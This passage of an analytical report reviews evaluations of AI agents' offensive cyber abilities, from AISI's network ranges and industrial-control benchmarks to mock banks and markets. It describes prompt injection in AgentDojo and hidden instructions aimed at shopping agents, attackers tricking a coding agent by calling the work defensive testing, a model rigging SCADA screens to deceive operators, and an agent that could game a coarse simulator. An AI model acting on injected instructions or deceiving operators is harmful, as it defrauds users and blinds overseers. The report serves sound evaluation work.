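More specific hints raised GPT-5.5's scores to 33.0% on the web flaws and 46.3% in the internal networks. Even with a list of the weaknesses, the best system in the test still missed more than half of the internal targets. This suggests that using a weakness to take control of a machine was often hard, as well as finding it.

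In the web tests, Liu and colleagues counted how many interactions it took to reach each flaw, where an interaction was a step such as logging in, opening a menu or submitting a form. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions deep but only 11% of those six deep. Agents tended to stay on pages that took few interactions to reach, so they never saw many flaws they might have been able to exploit. Conventional website scanners have the same problem.

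GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. It exploited 31 different web flaws over three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt. An attacker can keep trying, but a company that uses the same agent to check its own website can't assume from one clean report that the next run will also find nothing.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's next models did much better on long attacks. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the "High" level on its cyber risk scale. While GPT-6 Astra was still being tested, the company said it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for that model. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, or by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help.

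Irregular ran both models on CyScenarioBench, its test of whole attack campaigns. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, the gain depended on the level of difficulty:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
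| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and the newer model did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the numbers are too small to separate the levels, or the labels, which presumably reflect what people find hard, don't predict what a model finds hard. The Elite row is more informative because it shows that GPT-6 Astra still had clear limits on real systems.

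### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its first results from Zero Energy, which lacks several features that made The Last Ones easy. The three groups of Windows machines in its fictional company are separate Active Directory forests. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage employee accounts and PCs, and a forest is a self-contained collection of those accounts and machines with its own administrators.

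The network also has protections that The Last Ones lacks, some of which Help Net Security lists. Employees use single sign-on (one login for many services). Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer, so their passwords are less likely to turn up on an ordinary PC. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, which makes it harder to alter or read. Each machine runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious programs and blocks them.

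The models had to find their own route to the scrambled password of the research forest's main administrator. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete path to the password, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a news report that relies partly on other outlets' summaries.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

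On The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI allowed for each attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long, with a median of 42.6 hours. An agent that tended to lose track of its task after a few hours without human correction could not have produced these results.

The agents had no catalogue of known weaknesses to follow. According to AISI's technical report, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired tools as needed. The work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of Windows and network protocols. AISI had seen nothing like it on its earlier ranges. This is probably the main reason to take the result seriously, because an agent that can do its own research depends much less on the network having a familiar mistake.

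AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI also regards the results as a minimum. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them.

### The router error

The misconfigured router in Zero Energy let an agent's computer make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The agent could then contact protected internal servers, including those that manage the accounts, without first taking over any of the exposed machines.

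Security testers call this kind of starting point "assumed compromise". A company may let the testers it hires start inside its network to learn how much damage an intruder could do after breaking in. Zero Energy's agents started with less access than such testers often get. They could send messages to the servers but had no employee account and no password that the servers would accept.

So the published results measure only whether an agent connected to the internal network, but without an account on it, can gain control of the most protected part. AISI treats the router error as a change to the starting position. This seems right because the test was supposed to include a break-in through the exposed machines, though the agents arguably deserve some credit for using the error, since real companies misconfigure routers too.

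The error weakens the claim that the network was secure more than it weakens the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the head start can't explain why the two newer models succeeded. But according to Diario TI, AISI's own review missed the router error, so it may have missed other mistakes too. A careful human team might have found a path within a few weeks, even though nobody planted one.

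Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Nobody was watching the network during the runs, so they don't show whether the agents could have avoided a competent security team.

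### How much does the scaffold matter?

Differences in scores may come partly from the software around the model, called a scaffold. Several groups have built scaffolds for hacking. Liu and colleagues name PentestGPT and Incalmo, which connect a language model to penetration-testing tools and let it act in a live practice network. These scaffolds can handle work that a weaker model does badly, such as choosing a suitable tool or tracking which machines it has already tried.

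By the middle of 2026, strong models could do without attack-planning software, at least on some networks. Liu and colleagues ran all their models in general-purpose coding assistants without such software, and the best agents still took over nearly all of some networks.

Three of the models ran in the same assistant, Claude Code, which makes them easier to compare. In the internal networks, Claude Opus 4.7 took 15.0% of the targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12.2% and GLM-5.1 11.4%. These gaps are small and could be due to chance. On the web flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 14.5% and the other two 8.2% each. The comparison may still favour Opus 4.7, because Anthropic develops Claude Code for its own models. GPT-5.5 took about twice as many internal targets as any of them, but it ran in Codex, so its lead could come from the model, the assistant or both.

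*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides better evidence that the model matters most. It tested agents on practice networks from Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises; on MHBench, a set of eight scenarios with 2 to 30 machines; and on two military-style ranges with about 15 and 20 machines. With no defender present, success rates ranged from 41% to 100% across these settings. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the other models by wide margins in all three, and the study concludes that model ability is the dominant factor. The same model completed only half of The Last Ones on average, so scores also depend heavily on the network.

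Zero Energy adds to this evidence because the two Astra models made some of the tools that a specialised scaffold would once have supplied. But a scaffold may still make an agent faster or more reliable even when the agent can work without one, and AISI expects that a better scaffold could improve on its results. Real attackers also seem to find scaffolds worth building. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes operators who built a framework to coordinate a commercial coding agent and tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive testing.

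### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 took over all of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but took less than a third of the targets in the Fudan networks. Some of the gap may come from the model version, since AISI may have tested one adapted for security work. The Decoder calls the OpenAI model on AISI's chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, but AISI calls it GPT-5.5 in its own text. The two tests differ more clearly in their ranges and rules.

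AISI's agents got more time and more tokens. Under the two-hour limit that Liu and colleagues set, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12 on Zero Energy. The time limit can't fully explain GPT-5.5's results, though. Its runs in the Fudan networks lasted 85 minutes on average, so many must have ended early, either because the agent reached the step limit or because it decided it had finished. It used about 37 million tokens per attempt, if that is what the benchmark's cost figure counts. Recent models keep making progress well beyond 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, so some of those runs would probably have got further with a larger allowance.

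The scores also measure different things. On Zero Energy, an agent needs only one route to one password and can ignore machines off that route. In AgentCyberRange, it has to take over as many machines as possible, so an agent that finds one route and stops will score badly. Each of AISI's headline results also comes from a single network, where a model that happens to suit the network can score 100%. The Fudan score is an average over eight networks, some of which the agents hardly entered, so it is likely to rise more slowly as models improve. Irregular's set of campaigns shows the same pattern, with GPT-6 Astra at 59%, whereas AISI's results on Zero Energy went from no successes to success on every attempt between one OpenAI model and the next.

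The decoys, antivirus software, restarts and AI defenders also make some of the Fudan networks harder than The Last Ones. The agents adapted to some of these obstacles. When antivirus software deleted one of their programs, they could alter it and quickly get back in. They also repeatedly set off decoy alarms, which used up steps even when there was no defender to respond.

The rest of the contrast comes from when the tests were run. Liu and colleagues tested models available by June 2026, which excludes both Astra models. Their conclusion that existing systems "are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers" was reasonable for GPT-5.5 under their limits, but the same scores don't support it for GPT-6.2 Astra six months later.

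AISI's approach is more useful to a government that wants early warning, because it tests whether the strongest available model can complete an attack with a large budget. The Fudan benchmark is better for comparing systems and for seeing which parts of an attack they can't yet do. Other researchers can also check it. Nobody outside AISI and its partners can rerun The Last Ones or Zero Energy, so the public has to trust the institute's account of them, including its account of the router error. But AISI's secrecy also keeps developers from training models on its networks, whereas future models may well learn from the Fudan files.

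The easiest way to find out how much of the gap comes from the models would be to run GPT-6.2 Astra in the Fudan networks with a limit of two days instead of two hours. An evaluator with access to a version without safeguards could do this now. Most academic researchers lack that access and would probably run into refusals, as Liu and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.7.

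## How are power plants, water works and other physical processes simulated?

Intruders in an office network usually want data or accounts, but an attack on a power plant or water works does harm through the machinery, for instance by making a tank overflow or a generator stop. A range for such a target therefore needs a model of the physical process as well as a network, and the model has to respond to commands much as the real process would.

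### From the pump to the office

The lowest layer of an industrial system consists of sensors, which measure things such as water level or temperature, and actuators, such as pumps, valves and heaters, which change them. The PLC sits above them and repeats a short cycle in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sends commands to the actuators. The process responds, and the sensors register the change for the next cycle, forming a closed loop.

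Operators monitor and control the plant through screens, often run by a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from many controllers and sends them the operators' instructions. The last layer is the office network, usually separated from the control systems by firewalls and a buffer zone.

Many plants also have protection that works without any of these computers. For example, a float switch in a tank can cut power to the pump when the water reaches it. This hard-wired trip has no network address, so an intruder can't turn it off remotely. Protection written into the PLC's program is weaker, because someone who can change the controller's stored values may be able to bypass it.

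An intruder who reaches the control network still has to find out how to communicate with the controller, since manufacturers use different protocols. The intruder must then work out which stored values matter and how changing them will affect the process. Godse argues in an opinion article, *Beyond the digital perimeter*, that many people could break in but few ever understood the process well enough to predict the consequences. A useful industrial range should test both the ability to break in and the understanding of the process, and report the results separately.

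### Four ways to reproduce a plant

Designers can use real equipment for the whole plant, for part of it or for none of it.

| Method | What is real | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale plant | Controllers and a scaled-down process | Whether an attack moves actual equipment | Effects that depend on full size or on dangerous materials |
| Hardware in the loop | Controllers only | Whether an agent can operate a given maker's controller and steer a modelled process | Damage to equipment, and anything the equations omit |
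| Emulated controllers, simulated process | Control software, on ordinary computers | How an agent deals with control logic, over many cheap runs | Peculiarities of the makers' own devices |
| Pure simulation | Nothing | Whether an agent understands the process | Whether its commands would work on any actual controller |

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has built a small-scale water treatment plant with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and PLCs. PNNL runs it for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with other models that include a hydroelectric dam and a freight railway. The plant can overflow, mix its water wrongly or leave its operators unable to tell what is happening. Air bubbled through the tanks stands in for ozone, and LEDs stand in for the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. An exercise can therefore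 show that an attacker stopped the disinfection, but not how dangerous the water would have become. Timing doesn't carry over either, because a small tank and a city's reservoir fill at different speeds.

The plant is mainly for training people. In 2024, PNNL ran four sessions in which industry staff defended its models against simulated attacks (PNNL, 2024).

Real equipment can also be part of a much larger range. For NATO's Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute, a security training body, built a power-generation system from close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen teams had to keep the power on during an attack and could see turbines slow down and breakers open as a result of their decisions.

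The FBI's mock town in Huntsville, Alabama, emphasizes the connections between systems. TechSpot's *The FBI built a fake town in Alabama* (2026) describes a site of about 22,000 square feet with a hospital, a petrol station, a shop and furnished houses, all wired together and run from more than 200 servers. The Next Web's *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (2026) adds a power company and counts 1,400 students since February 2025. The "agents" in that title are human. Trainees can follow an attack from a device in someone's home to a larger network, or study how an attack on a hospital spreads. None of the systems connects to the outside world. The town is good for learning how intrusions spread and how to investigate them, but it seems a poor fit for testing AI agents, which need dozens of runs from an identical starting state.

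Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a computer that simulates the physical process. Tests are easier to repeat because there is no water to drain between runs and no physical process to damage. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connects PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. The computer writes simulated sensor readings into the PLC's memory, reads the PLC's commands and updates the simulation.

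Before testing any agent, they ran each combination for an hour without interference to check that the process stayed normal. They then ran a hidden script that reached the attacker's goal, to check that the goal was possible. AISI couldn't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone whether the Zero Energy network had a way in, and this second check removes that ambiguity. A PLC also keeps its stored values between runs, so the software restored the starting values each time and did not start until it had verified them.

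Zhou and colleagues also built a cheaper version with software controllers, which leaves out some of the difficulty of real hardware. In all 60 runs on the software version, the agent changed a value that affected the process, compared with 137 of 240 runs on the real PLCs. The software version used one common industrial protocol, whereas the real devices used four. Once an agent had changed such a value, though, it reached the physical goal about as often on software (50%) as on hardware (55%).

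The software version was a fair test of controlling the process, but it made getting through to the controller far too easy. Real hardware was not an obstacle in itself, since almost every run could read the controller's data on two of the four real PLCs. The other two caused nearly all the trouble, apparently because their protocols are less familiar or harder to set up. An evaluator with a small budget could probably learn more from two real controllers that are hard to communicate with than from twenty copies of an easy emulated one.

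Software-only plants are still useful for questions that don't depend on a particular manufacturer's equipment. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, tested whether agents searching for weaknesses would damage the plant. Four models each had 30 minutes in a simulated water works. Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 known weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its regular health checks during the run. The other three models found one or two weaknesses each and left the plant undisturbed. Each model had only one run, so the results are only illustrative, but they suggest that an industrial range should record side effects as well as successes.

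### Models, shadows and twins

Sellers of simulated plants often call them digital twins. A stricter usage common in engineering distinguishes three kinds of simulation by how data moves between the copy and the physical system. A digital model has no automatic link to the system, so people have to enter any measurements by hand. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the system but sends nothing back. A digital twin exchanges data in both directions, so a change in the copy can change the original.

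By this standard, a simulated copy of an office's heating system that takes readings from the building's thermometers is a shadow. It becomes a twin when it can also turn up the building's radiators. In looser usage, "twin" covers both.

Many products sold as digital twins are only models, because a live connection to a plant is difficult to set up. It requires a particular working plant, reliable sensors, and an owner willing to open the control network to an outside product. A vendor can build a model without any of these and sell it to many customers. *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, a marketing page from the consultancy Booz Allen, describes a "Cyber Digital Twin Framework" that emulates hardware, connects real devices for hardware-in-the-loop testing and records data for analysis. These functions are useful in a testbed, but none requires a link to a working plant.

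A digital shadow is safer than a true twin for testing an AI agent because it cannot send settings to the plant. If a twin can, an agent that breaks into it might be able to do so too. A shadow can also supply a realistic starting state, such as the plant's tank levels and pump settings on a particular morning. The evaluator can then cut the connection before the agent starts, which turns the shadow into a model. The test depends on how closely that model behaves like the plant, and the label "twin", "shadow" or "model" is little guide to that.

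### A tank that fills in 250 seconds

A single tank is enough to show how a simulator's design can change a result. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and 0.004 cubic metres of water (4 litres) flows in each second with nothing flowing out. The level rises by

0.004 ÷ 2 = 0.002 metres, or 2 mm, per second.

If the water starts 0.5 metres below the rim and rises 0.002 metres per second while the pump is on, the tank overflows after 0.5 ÷ 0.002 = 250 seconds. An agent can therefore cause a flood by keeping the pump on for a little over four minutes.

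Now suppose the simulator updates only once a minute. If the pump is on at an update, the simulator adds a full minute's water, which raises the level by 120 mm. An agent switches the pump on at the start and off after 270 seconds. In a real tank, the water would reach the rim at 250 seconds, and 80 litres would spill in the next 20 seconds. The simulator adds 120 mm at each of the first four updates, bringing the level to 480 mm. At the fifth update the pump is off, so it adds nothing. It records no overflow, and the agent gets no credit for a successful attack.

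The simulator can also report an overflow that wouldn't happen in a real tank. If an agent happens to switch the pump on for two seconds around each update, the simulator adds 120 mm five times and reports an overflow after 300 seconds. The pump has run for only ten seconds in total, which would raise the water in a real tank by 20 mm. An agent that learns from feedback could discover this trick and appear to be highly skilled at sabotage.

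Faster updates mostly fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues recorded their processes every tenth of a second, and the level in this tank moves 0.2 mm in that time. Ho's checks came every 20 seconds, in which the level moves 40 mm. Checks that far apart can catch a long disturbance but could miss a short one. The right rate depends on the process. Updating once a minute might be enough for a large reservoir but would be far too slow for an electrical fault.

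A missing safety trip causes a different error, which changing the update rate won't fix. Suppose the real tank has a float switch 0.4 metres above the starting level that cuts the pump's power. The water reaches the switch after 200 seconds, the pump stops, and the tank never overflows. A simulator without the switch shows a flood at 250 seconds, so an attack that would fail on the real tank appears to succeed. If the designers include the trip but write it into the PLC's program, the result depends on whether the agent can find and alter it, although no command sent over the network could alter the real switch.

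Including a trip also improves the test, because the agent then has to understand the process. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest task, the agent had to hold a tank above 85% full for 30 seconds, while the control program forced the level down at 90%. Opening everything and waiting could set off this protection, so the agent had to keep the level between 85% and 90%. Agents succeeded in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a relevant value. The result shows that a protection set only for extremes can leave a harmful range below its threshold. A simulator with no trip, or with one at the wrong level, would have hidden this.

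### Cooling Tower

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models in its comparison, which ended in February 2026, completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. No run got past the third step, but these were the first models to complete any step reliably.

Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range in April. It got stuck in the IT sections, and AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. In May, a later checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. As on The Last Ones, the agents started with access and faced no defenders.

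AISI's warning becomes clearer if the range is treated as two parts, an IT part and an OT part that the agent can attempt only after the IT part:

P(finish) = P(pass IT) × P(finish OT, having passed IT).

An agent that never gets past the IT part of a range gets the same score whether it knows nothing about industrial control or excels at it. A low score on Cooling Tower is therefore no reassurance that a model lacks OT skill, particularly if a person could help it past the office network.

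Success is more informative. If the May checkpoint's true success rate is 30%, it must pass the IT part at least 30% of the time and, having passed it, finish the OT part at least 30% of the time. It might have passed the IT part in all ten runs and finished the OT part in three, or passed the IT part in only three runs and finished the OT part each time. These two models would pose very different risks to a water company whose control network can be reached through a contractor's laptop.

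Reporting how many runs reached the OT part would separate the two factors. Starting some runs inside the control network would be more reliable, because even a model that is weak at IT could then attempt the industrial steps. Even then, one range with one imagined plant can't show a general ability to operate industrial equipment, because Zhou and colleagues' results varied so much from one controller to another.

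AISI has since built "a series of harder ranges", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no plant to attack, so the Astra models' success there isn't evidence about OT. Their success does make the IT part of an industrial attack look like much less of a barrier.

### What agents have done on industrial equipment

PNNL used its scale-model water works for one of the earlier trials, in the summer of 2025. Its researchers built an agent called ALOHA on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help defenders re-create known attacks. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out on an isolated copy of the target, so the defender can see whether new protections stop it.

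PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that a test involving an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours. The laboratory estimates that the usual reconstruction would have taken weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the scaffold included ready-made tools for some actions. When one failed, the model detected the failure and used another known method to get past the same Windows security feature.

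This is good evidence that agents can save skilled people a lot of time, but weaker evidence of what an agent could do by itself, because the agent worked from a description of the attack. Neither organisation gives a success rate or says what happened to the water.

Frenos, a security company, tested only planning. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the US did so in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets and used simulated environments. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have, mistakes that would have shown up at once on a real controller. Frenos said that the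 study didn't show AI carrying out attacks unaided.

Zhou and colleagues tested execution by having five models try to push a simulated process into a harmful state through a PLC they could reach over the network. The models were given the controller's address, the goal and a rough description of the process, and they could monitor some of its readings. They weren't told the protocol, the program or which stored values controlled what. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

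| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Identified the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures happened at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read anything from the controller, and in another 62 it changed a relevant value but couldn't hold the process where it wanted. Hardly any runs failed in between, so an agent that could read the controller could nearly always write to it too. The hardest process had four connected tanks, and the agent had to raise the level in one while keeping another within a narrow band. On that process, only 11 of the 33 runs that made a relevant change succeeded.

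GPT-5.5 accounted for 38 of the 75 successes. It succeeded in 79% of its runs, and at least once on every combination of controller and process. The other four models together succeeded in 19% of theirs. An average over all five models is a poor measure of the risk, since an attacker would choose the best one. The scoring counted refusals as failures, which may have lowered some models' results. GPT-5.5 is clearly weaker than the Astra models on AISI's ranges, so the newest models would probably do better.

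In a repeat of 90 runs, Zhou and colleagues showed the agents more of the plant's internal readings. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. This partly answers Godse's point about scarce process knowledge. An agent that can see the readings can make up for some of what it doesn't know by trying a change, watching the effect and adjusting. Evaluators should therefore report exactly what the agent could see, because a more detailed status display can raise the score as much as a better model might.

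The study covers only the end of an attack, after the agent has reached the controller. Each test involved one controller, with no office network to cross, no operator to notice that the tank was too full and no equipment to damage.

In October 2026, Booz Allen tested AI models in a Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes hundreds of IT and OT devices arranged in the zones of a working plant, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took over the robotic arm and moved it.

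The SCADA test shows why a range needs operator screens. A model first altered the wrong version of the screens, noticed that nothing had changed, then found the version in use and replaced what the control room saw. From the same SCADA gateway, it could also have sent commands to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. It recognized that it could do both at once and "make the operator screens lie". PLCBench can't measure this kind of deception because it has no operators.

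Some protections worked, at least temporarily. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment itself prevented a remote motor start. Firewalls and barriers between zones slowed the models, but they often found a way around them. The models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so a plant with better passwords and authentication might have taken longer to compromise.

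InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the findings are preliminary and that Booz Allen declined to name the two models. The models were less independent than the result suggests, because a person had to approve each use of a weakness and each action with a physical effect. This was sensible around a robotic arm, but it let a human stop a bad move. Help Net Security says the models received only the boundaries of the network, while InfoCom says they also received general directions. The eight-out-of-eight result counts objectives rather than attempts, so it isn't a success rate. Booz Allen also sells protection for industrial systems, which gives it a reason to publicise alarming results.

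CESER (2026), the cybersecurity office of the US Department of Energy, has announced Stormbreaker, a testbed that other organisations can use to test language models and agents in power systems and other OT. CESER developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no results, but these experiments could show how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from a simulated plant that is easy to attack.

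## How are banks, shops, markets and social networks mocked up?

A bank is easier to imitate than a waterworks because most of what an agent can act on in a bank is already data. An account is a row in a table, and a payment lowers the number in one row and raises it in another. A program that keeps this table and enforces the bank's rules will look like a bank to an agent, and an evaluator can check afterwards where the money went.

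The people on a platform are harder to imitate than its rules. A fraud succeeds only if somebody believes the fraudster, and a rumour spreads only if people pass it on. To test either one, an evaluator has to simulate the victims or the audience, and the outcome depends on how they react. Many mock platforms combine exact accounts with invented customers, so it matters whether a score came from the rules or from the simulated people.

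### A bank made of tables and tools

A mock bank has a state, which is all its data at a given moment: balances, past payments, standing orders and the user's files. It also has tools, which are functions the agent calls to read or change that data, such as one that lists recent payments and another that sends money. The tools' code enforces the bank's rules, so a payment tool might reject a transfer larger than the account balance.

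*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a bank of this kind, along with an office workspace, a team chat and a travel agency. It tests how agents handle prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as an email or a bill. The agent works for an honest user, so the scores measure how easily an outsider can hijack a helpful agent, not whether an agent could plan a theft itself. The same mock bank would work for studying both questions.

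The bank has 11 tools. It comes with 16 tasks that a user might set, such as paying a bill, and 9 goals that an attacker might have, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases, and the four environments together have 629.

For each task and each goal, a short function compares the state before and after the run and returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over asking a language model to judge the run, because an injected instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Each task also comes with a list of tool calls that would complete it, which shows that the task is possible. Zhou and colleagues' hidden script did the same job for simulated tanks.

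In the 2024 results, which are now dated, models solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even with no attacker present, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, apparently because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they obeyed the attacker. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that an agent is safe or that it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants.

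### Scoring one payment

Suppose a user has £1,200 in a mock bank account and asks an agent to pay the water bill. The bill is a file showing £85 due to Northside Water, and an attacker has added an instruction to send £500 to the attacker's account. The user's check passes if the account's state after the agent finishes contains exactly one new payment, of £85 to Northside Water. The attacker's check passes if that state contains a payment of £500 to the attacker.

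| What the agent did | Final balance | User's check | Attacker's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid Northside Water £85 | £1,115 | Pass | Fail |
| Paid Northside Water £85 and the attacker £500 | £615 | Fail | Pass |
| Paid only the attacker | £700 | Fail | Pass |
| Paid nobody | £1,200 | Fail | Fail |
| Paid Northside Water twice | £1,030 | Fail | Fail |
| Paid £85 to Northside Gas by mistake | £1,115 | Fail | Fail |

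The first and last rows end with the same balance, so the check has to look at the list of payments as well as the balance. The fourth row shows why AgentDojo reports success rates for both the user's task and the attacker's. An agent that refuses to do anything is secure against every attack but completes none of the user's tasks.

Comparing end states can also miss what the agent did along the way. If the bank had a daily limit of £400, the payment tool would reject the attacker's £500 payment, the final state would look normal, and the evaluator would record the agent as safe even though it had done what the attacker asked. A log of attempted payments would catch this. The log matters even more when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would commit fraud on its own initiative, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence of that as a successful one.

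### Later versions of the same idea

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) expands it from 629 to over 900 pairs of tasks and attacker goals, and supports using fixed checks for the same reason AgentDojo's designers did. The paper also describes a control in which AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's goal openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence that it resisted.

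AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, covers shopping, software projects and daily errands. Its tasks are longer, and the agent has to change its plan as it goes. Some of the third-party text contains instructions that the agent should follow, which prevents it from doing well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. That strategy could work on a test where all such instructions were hostile, but the agent couldn't help a user return a parcel by following the steps on the shop's website.

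*StepGuard* uses both benchmarks to test a guard model, a second AI system that checks each tool call before it runs. It also uses AgentHarm, in which the user is the criminal and asks for help with fraud, harassment or hacking over several steps. AgentHarm is closer to this report's question, but it mainly measures whether an agent refuses.

### Markets where both sides use agents

A shop or market needs sellers as well as accounts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft, is an open-source market in which each customer and each business has an agent. An agent can take five kinds of action: search for businesses, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and collect incoming messages. The customers and businesses are synthetic. Restaurants, for instance, have menus, prices and amenities such as live music. The larger version of the market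 has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The score for one purchase is

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price paid, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't, and *V* is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. *V* is then $22. If the agent buys the dish for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, the utility is $12. If there is no outdoor seating, it is −$10, which is worse than buying nothing. Adding up the utilities of all purchases gives the customers' total welfare.

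The accounts and scores are exact, but the conversations that lead to a purchase are not, because language models write both sides. Bansal and colleagues found that the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. The paper reports that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, but the effect was smaller for some models. When GPT-4.1 was buying from contractors, it took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%, which is less than five times as often. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, which depends on how much worse the first offer was.

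When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design caused part of the drop. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses receives more poor offers early on, and it tends to accept early offers.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat, using tactics that ranged from invented awards and reviews to hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. In this test, that business was a fixed piece of text. To test whether an agent could run a fraud, the business would need to be an agent that can talk, adjust its prices and try again, which the environment already allows.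 Bansal and colleagues also note that nobody in their market learns from past purchases. In a real market, customers who had lost money would probably complain or leave.

### Order books

Financial markets have more precise rules than restaurants. A stock exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists offers to buy or sell with their prices and quantities. It matches the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

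Suppose the order book has 100 shares for sale at £10.02 and 200 at £10.05. An agent that buys 250 shares at once gets the first 100 for £1,002 and the other 150 for £1,507.50. It pays £2,509.50 in all, about £10.04 a share, and the cheapest shares left cost £10.05. A simulator can calculate all of this exactly from the order book.

How a simulated market responds to an agent's trade depends on the other traders. A simulator that replays a recorded day's orders sends the same orders whatever the agent does, so a large purchase may seem to have little lasting effect on the price. The alternative is to fill the market with programmed traders that respond to the order book. ABIDES, an open-source simulator first described in 2019, does this with an exchange that keeps the order book and many trading programs that send it messages.

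The choice between replaying recorded market data and using programmed traders is most important in tests of market manipulation, such as whether an agent could mislead others by placing orders it plans to withdraw. In a replay, the scheme would always fail because the recorded traders can't react to the agent. Programmed traders can be misled only in the ways their rules allow, and a naive rule would make the scheme look easy. The agent's profit can be calculated exactly in both cases, but it depends as much on how the other traders behave as on what the agent does.

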